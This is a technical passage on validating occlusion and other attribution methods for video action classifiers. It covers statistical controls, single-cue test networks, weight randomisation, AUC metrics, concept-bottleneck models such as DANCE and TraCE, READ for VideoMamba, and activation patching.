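The classifier uses motion and appearance equally in only one of the four classes, even though both cues average 0.57 across them. Averages can also hide differences between clips within a class, so it helps to plot the clips individually. If both shares are low, the classifier needs the cues together. If the classifier relies on motion, the cue can be identified as trajectory only if changing the path also lowers the score.

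#### Intervals over clips and seeds

Bootstrapping the clips is a simple way to get an interval. This involves drawing the same number of clips at random with replacement, recalculating the average, and repeating the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. If several clips come from one source video, the bootstrap should resample whole videos instead of individual clips, because clips from the same video are not independent.

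Small samples are common because Shapley values take so many model runs. For this reason, Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used only 50 or 60 questions from each dataset when they calculated Shapley values for the frames and words given to six video-language models. If a study finds that 60% of 50 clips depend on motion, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 46% to 74%, so the result doesn't establish that most clips depend on motion.

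Resampling clips measures the uncertainty about one trained network. To support a claim about an architecture, researchers also need to train several copies from different random seeds and report each copy's result. Zhao and colleagues trained three copies for each of nine combinations of dataset and model, and their Shapley ranking beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of the 27 runs. They report a probability below one in a million of this happening by chance. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but runs on the same dataset share their data, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.

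Testing many classes also produces false alarms. With the 174 classes of Something-Something V2 and a 5% error rate, about nine classes would pass the test by chance.

#### Random masks of equal size

To interpret the score drop from covering an object, the experimenter needs to know how much any mask of that size lowers the score. The control for each clip is to cover other places with masks of the same area, duration, movement and fill. By chance alone, the object's mask would cause a larger drop than all of 19 randomly placed masks 1 time in 20. When the test freezes or hides frames, the control is to freeze or hide the same number of randomly chosen frames.

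In this control for the MC3-18 subsets, random selections of the same size, usually a single frame, lowered the probability by only 13% on average. Most frames in a typical UCF101 clip, not just the chosen one, were therefore nearly sufficient alone.

The chosen subsets had an average loss of −41%, meaning that the probability rose. A probability cannot exceed 1, so clips that started with a low probability must account for much of this average. Ratios are unstable when the starting score is small, and the shares for motion and appearance are unstable when f(both) is close to f(neither). Price and Damen also warn that frame values are uninformative when the class score is very low. Clips with either problem should count as undetermined, and the report should state how many there were, because leaving them out without saying so would make the remaining verdicts look more general than they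 are.

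## Testing whether an occlusion result can be trusted

The strongest test of an occlusion procedure is to run it on classifiers that can use only one known cue and count how often it identifies that cue. Ordinary classifiers don't allow this check, because nobody knows whether a result such as "this classifier uses motion" is correct.

### Classifiers with a known cue

Training networks on the path-only, shape-only and texture-only sets supplies such classifiers.

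1. Train several networks on each set from different random seeds, using the architecture of the classifier under study. All three sets should draw their paths, outlines and textures from the same collections.
2. Run the leak tests on each set, and keep only the networks that are accurate on new clips.
3. Fix the masks, the fill, the form of the class score and the cut-offs before looking at any results.
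4. Give every network the same agreement clips, in which all three cues indicate the same class.
5. Have someone who does not know the training sets run the test and record one verdict per network.
6. Compare the verdicts with the training sets.

The following results, for 20 networks per cue, are invented.

| Cue in training | Verdict: trajectory | Verdict: shape | Verdict: texture | Undetermined |
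|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 14 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Shape | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Texture | 0 | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The test identifies the correct cue for 43 of the 60 networks, or 72%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three cues. Seven of the nine wrong answers confuse shape with texture, so changing the outline probably also disturbs the texture, or changing the texture disturbs the outline. The test also leaves a quarter of the trajectory networks undetermined. These rates are rough because each row has only 20 networks. For 14 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 90%.

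This test's "trajectory" verdict is right 14 times out of 15, but that figure depends on each row having the same number of networks. If only 5% of the classifiers that people test in practice relied on trajectory, the verdict would be right only about 60% of the time with the same error rates.

The replacement outlines and textures have to come from the collections used in training. Broomé and colleagues found that a network that relies only on an object's path can still fail on unfamiliar objects, so a new outline could lower its score and lead to the wrong conclusion that it relies on shape.

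Single-cue networks are also simpler than real ones. A harder version of the test adds networks that can classify a video from either of two cues, because redundancy is a common reason occlusion gives wrong results. If the classifier under study started from pre-trained weights, its single-cue copies should start from the same weights.

It is unclear whether anyone has published this check for trajectory, shape and texture together. Uchiyama et al. and Vasu et al. evaluated their methods on networks trained on real footage, and which cues those networks use is unknown. Broomé et al. trained path-only networks, but used them to compare architectures rather than to test an attribution method.

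### Randomising the weights

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. Parameter randomisation tests this by replacing the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputing the map after each step. If the map barely changes, it reflects something in the clip, such as edges or moving regions, rather than the trained weights.

Uchiyama and colleagues ran this check on R3D for both AOSA and its first-order approximation. The maps degraded as more layers were randomised, so both methods passed. However, the evidence is a single figure for one architecture, and they didn't measure how similar the maps were. A more convincing test would report the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps, averaged over many clips and several random draws.

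Occlusion passes this check easily because it measures the network's output, and new weights almost always produce different scores. AOSA's map could still be misleading. If a random network gives every occluded clip about the same score, the map reduces to that score multiplied by the average of the masks. The masks follow optical flow, so the map can show where things moved. Averaging the score drops over the masks that hid each pixel avoids this, since equal drops give a flat map.

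A map can pass the randomisation test without identifying the right cue. In the disc clip, the trajectory classifier and the pixel-pattern classifier both produce a bright ring, and randomising either network destroys it. Passing also doesn't rule out distribution shift. If a trained network reacts badly to grey patches, that reaction depends on its weights, so randomising them can remove it too.

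### Insertion AUC and mask size

Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion AUC favours larger masks when the mask values are close to 0 or 1. They compare two masks that cover shares a₁ and a₂ of a clip, where a₁ is smaller, under these assumptions:

- The smaller mask lies inside the larger one, and both rank their shared pixels in the same order.
- Restoring pixels never lowers the score, and each pixel within a mask adds no more than the one before it.
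- Once all of a mask's own pixels are back, the score stays flat until the entire clip is complete.
- Between a₁ and a₂, the larger mask's score rises with a slope of at least σ.

The two curves are identical up to a₁. After that, the smaller mask's curve is flat while the larger mask's curve keeps rising, and the gap between them contains a triangle:

AUC of larger mask − AUC of smaller mask ≥ ½ × σ × (a₂ − a₁)²

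With masks that cover 10% and 50% of the clip and a slope of 0.5, the bound is 0.04. The bound leaves out the larger mask's lead from a₂ to the end, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.14. Vasu and colleagues describe the margin as linear in the difference in area, but the bound they prove is quadratic. The omitted part is linear in that difference for a given a₂.

The assumptions conflict. Just before the last pixel returns, both procedures have normally restored the same pixels, so the network must give both clips the same score. Yet the assumptions require the larger mask to have a higher score at that point. The proof therefore does not cover ordinary masks, even if the tendency it describes is real.

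Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised, and they ran an experiment without them. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed share of the pixels from a gradient-based importance ranking and choosing the rest at random. They enlarged each mask from 5% to 60% of the clip. The table shows three of their five cases.

| Pixels from the ranking | Insertion AUC, 5% mask | Insertion AUC, 60% mask | Deletion AUC, 5% mask | Deletion AUC, 60% mask |
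|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

With larger masks, insertion AUC rose by between 16% and 61% across all five cases, while deletion AUC fell by between 9% and 12%. Both changes are improvements, but the gain in insertion was much larger.

Part of the large mask's gain on insertion is justified because it contains far more of the evidence. In the last row, pixels from the ranking make up 54% of the clip for the large mask and 4.5% for the small one. The experiment does not separate this benefit from the effect of mask size itself. Comparing methods is fairer when each produces a mask of the same area. The argument applies only to near-binary masks, not to heatmaps with a full range of values.

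### Deletion and pointing

Vasu and colleagues use deletion AUC as their main measure because mask size affects it less. But their deletion test blurs pixels and copies frames, just as their optimiser does. If blur lowers the classifier's score through distribution shift, the optimiser can select the pixels where blur lowers it most, and the resulting mask will get a better deletion AUC.

They also chose their loss weights by searching over 100 trials on held-out clips for low deletion AUC and high insertion AUC, so good results on these metrics partly reflect that search. An independent test would use a different fill from the one that produced the masks, such as inpainted background instead of blur. If the methods rank the same under both fills, their scores are less likely to depend on the fill.

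Scoring maps made without using the network helps to interpret both metrics. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, subtracted deletion AUC from insertion AUC, using the dataset's mean colour to fill hidden regions. On Something-Something V2, a map that always ranked the centre of the frame first scored 0.101, while a random map scored −0.031. A map can therefore score about 0.13 above random just by favouring the centre, where important things tend to be.

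The pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest spot falls on or near the person, needs a similar control. A box of 40 by 80 pixels covers 26% of a 112 by 112 pixel frame. With the 7-pixel margin that Uchiyama and colleagues allow around the box, a random point would count as a hit 40% of the time. A map that always points to the centre could score higher.

The pointing game assumes that the classifier relies on the person, so its scores are most useful when the experimenter already knows where the evidence is, as with a network trained on a single-cue dataset. Even then, the scores cannot distinguish between cues that belong to the same object.

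### Filtering maps for change over time

Another way to check an occlusion result is to compare it with a method that has different weaknesses, such as the filter that Hiley and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. The filter keeps only the part of an attribution map that changes over time. It uses an existing map to estimate how much motion contributed to a decision, so it doesn't need frozen or shuffled clips, which might confuse the network.

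A map can change over time even if the classifier ignores motion. In the disc clip, relevance rises and falls at each place the disc passes, so the filter would keep the moving bright spot in a pixel-pattern classifier's map. The filter can also remove relevance that comes from motion. A wheel that spins on the spot may produce steady relevance in one place, which the filter would remove even if the classifier relied on the spinning. The filter therefore separates steady from changing relevance, which is not quite the same as separating appearance from motion.

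If the filtered map indicates motion but freezing the clip barely lowers the score, moving appearance is a likely explanation.

### Pose, object and scene concepts in DANCE

Occlusion measures how much a place or moment in a video matters, but the experimenter has to infer what kind of evidence it contains. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts from a list of named features. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) presents DANCE, a concept bottleneck model for video that uses three kinds of concept.

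The motion concepts are typical sequences of human poses, which DANCE finds by estimating body joints in short clips and grouping similar sequences. A language model lists objects and scenes that are likely to accompany each action. A frozen video network supplies the features, one new layer turns them into concept activations, and a final linear layer turns the activations into class scores:

contribution of a concept to a class = concept activation × weight for that class

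DANCE can divide its class score among poses, objects and scenes. For a bench-press clip, the three largest contributions came from lowering and lifting motions and from the object "bench". An experimenter can also change one of these contributions without altering the clip. For one clip, DANCE predicted "table tennis shot" largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club". With that concept switched off, it correctly predicted "cricket shot".

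With this structure, DANCE was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on the same frozen network, scoring 91.1% versus 89.7% on KTH and 87.5% versus 88.4% on UCF101. In a user study, people rated how well each concept matched the motion in example clips. Pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, while motion descriptions written by a language model averaged 2.3.

Those ratings measure how clear the concepts are, not whether the network detects them from motion. A layer trained to predict "lifting" could do so from the barbell alone, and its output would still count as a motion concept. Playing a clip backwards is a better test. When one bowing clip was reversed, DANCE's prediction changed to "burpee", with standing-up motions among the main concepts. One example does not establish that the motion concepts generally respond to motion.

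DANCE also explains a newly trained model, so its results may not apply to the classifier someone already uses. Its motion concepts cover only human poses, so they cannot represent the path of a ball.

### Trajectory concepts in TraCE

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces poses with trajectories. It estimates optical flow in several short segments of a clip and follows points from frame to frame. It then discards weak movement and groups the remaining trajectories by their displacements. Each group is a motion concept, which may come from a hand, an object or a whole person. Object and scene concepts again cover appearance.

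In Something-Something V2 clips with marked hands and objects, 64.5% of TraCE's evidence for the ten most important concepts per clip fell within the hand boxes and 63.5% within the object boxes. For DANCE, the figures were 42.3% and 7.6%.

TraCE can remove evidence for one direction of movement while leaving the rest of the clip's evidence in place, which no pixel mask can do. To test this, every trajectory concept was given a fixed direction label, and the same number of concepts was switched off in each of three conditions. The table shows the results for action classes that differ in direction.

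| Concepts switched off | Accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | – |
| True direction | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Opposite direction | 82.2% | 3.6% |
| Random, excluding the true direction | 82.1% | 3.7% |

This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on concepts associated with the correct direction. The comparison with equal numbers of other concepts rules out a general effect of switching concepts off. The developers repeated the test on video questions, but they used only 28 examples, and the model initially answered 13 of them correctly.

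On UCF101, it was less clear that switching off the highest-ranked trajectory concepts hurt performance more than switching off random ones. This could be because appearance often identifies the action in that dataset, or because the ranking is less accurate there.

TraCE represents short movements better than whole paths. Its training labels record how often each kind of trajectory occurs in a clip, but not where or in what order. For example, an object that follows a square clockwise from the top left moves right, down, left and up, and one that follows it anticlockwise makes the same four movements in a different order. If each segment covers only one side of the square, both clips get the same labels. With longer segments that include the corners, the labels could differ.

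Like DANCE, TraCE is a new model built on a frozen network. It tests only what this new model uses, so an occlusion result for the original classifier still has to be checked separately.

### Reading contributions from a state-space model

READ can explain an existing classifier without retraining it, provided that the classifier is a VideoMamba network. VideoMamba is a state-space model, which takes in the patches of a clip one after another and keeps a running state:

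new state = decay × old state + input from the current patch

The decay and the input depend on the clip, but for a given clip they are fixed numbers. The final state is therefore a sum with one term per patch. With three patches, inputs of 4, 2 and 1, and a decay of 0.5 at each step, the terms are 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1. The three patches contribute equally even though their inputs differ, because the earlier inputs have decayed over more steps.

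READ computes these terms in every block of the network and estimates how much each one raises or lowers the class score. It takes one forward pass and roughly a tenth of a second on a medium-sized VideoMamba, whereas occlusion requires a separate run for every mask. It also measures contributions on the intact clip.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with three other kinds of map, scoring each by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. The table shows READ's scores for whole frames and for places within frames, alongside those of the strongest alternative, MambaLRP, which traces a decision backwards through the network.

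| Dataset | Frames, READ | Frames, MambaLRP | Places, READ | Places, MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN (instructional videos) | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.467 | 0.564 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.536 |
| Something-Something V2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.364 | 0.451 |

READ ranked frames better on two of the three datasets, although its lead on Kinetics-400 was small. It ranked frames worse on Something-Something V2, where motion matters most, and ranked locations within frames worse on all three. The comparison did not include an occlusion method.

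The study also revealed a bias toward the first frame that an ordinary map would not make obvious. VideoMamba scans the clip in both directions, and the first frame comes last in the backward scan, just before the classifier reads the state. Layer-CAM, a gradient-based map, gave the first frame the highest value in 86.7% of 300 Kinetics clips. The rate was 67.0% for MambaLRP and 28.0% for READ, compared with about 6% by chance. Hiding the first frame and measuring the drop would show whether the frame matters that much.

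READ's sum is exact only within each block. Its estimate for the final score ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. In later blocks, a patch can also contain information from other patches, so a high value at one place does not mean the evidence originated there. The result is again a single map that does not separate motion from appearance.

### Two bowling clips with the same label

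A classifier can contain information that has almost no effect on its class scores. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) looked for such information in a video transformer trained on Kinetics-400, using two bowling clips. The ball hits the pins in one clip and rolls into the gutter in the other. The network labelled both "bowling", with logits of 17.0 and 16.5.

Chereddy subtracted the network's internal activations for the gutter clip from those for the strike clip. The size of the difference grew from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at the last layer, so the network represented the clips differently despite giving them the same label.

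The next step was activation patching, which copies one component's output from the strike run into the gutter run and measures how much of the final difference returns. Attention blocks, which pass information between patches, restored part of the difference, but MLP blocks, which process each patch separately, had the larger effect. Occlusion cannot measure the effect of each component because it changes the input and measures only the output.

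Zeroing the 10% of patches that contributed most to "bowling" lowered its logit by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the network computes the outcome separately from the label. Redundancy could also explain the small drops, since the other 90% of the patches still showed the lane, the player and much of the movement.

The study's main weakness is that it compares only two clips, which differ in more than the outcome. A simple linear classifier could tell their activations apart perfectly at the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. Growth in later layers might reflect the outcome, or the network could be amplifying some other difference between the clips. Repeating the comparison on many pairs that differ only in where the ball goes would help show which.

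### Dependence and representation

Occlusion shows what the class score depends on, but it doesn't show how the network represents it. If freezing a clip leaves the score unchanged, the network may still encode the motion in detail. Kowal and colleagues' unit analysis and the linear classifier in *Which Way Did It Move?* can detect motion information that the score doesn't use.

If reversing the disc's path lowers the score, the network uses the direction of motion, but it could compute that direction in several ways. One network might detect local motion in its first layers and combine it later. Another might locate the disc in each frame and compare those positions in its later layers. The two networks could give matching scores on every altered clip.

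Activation patching could help distinguish these two networks. The experimenter would run each network on a clockwise clip and an anticlockwise clip, then copy activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying an entire layer would carry over everything the later layers need, so the experimenter should copy only the activations at a few places and moments. If activations from a pair of neighbouring frames already shift the score at an early layer, the network has probably encoded local motion there. If they shift the score only at layers near the output, the network probably compares positions in its later layers.
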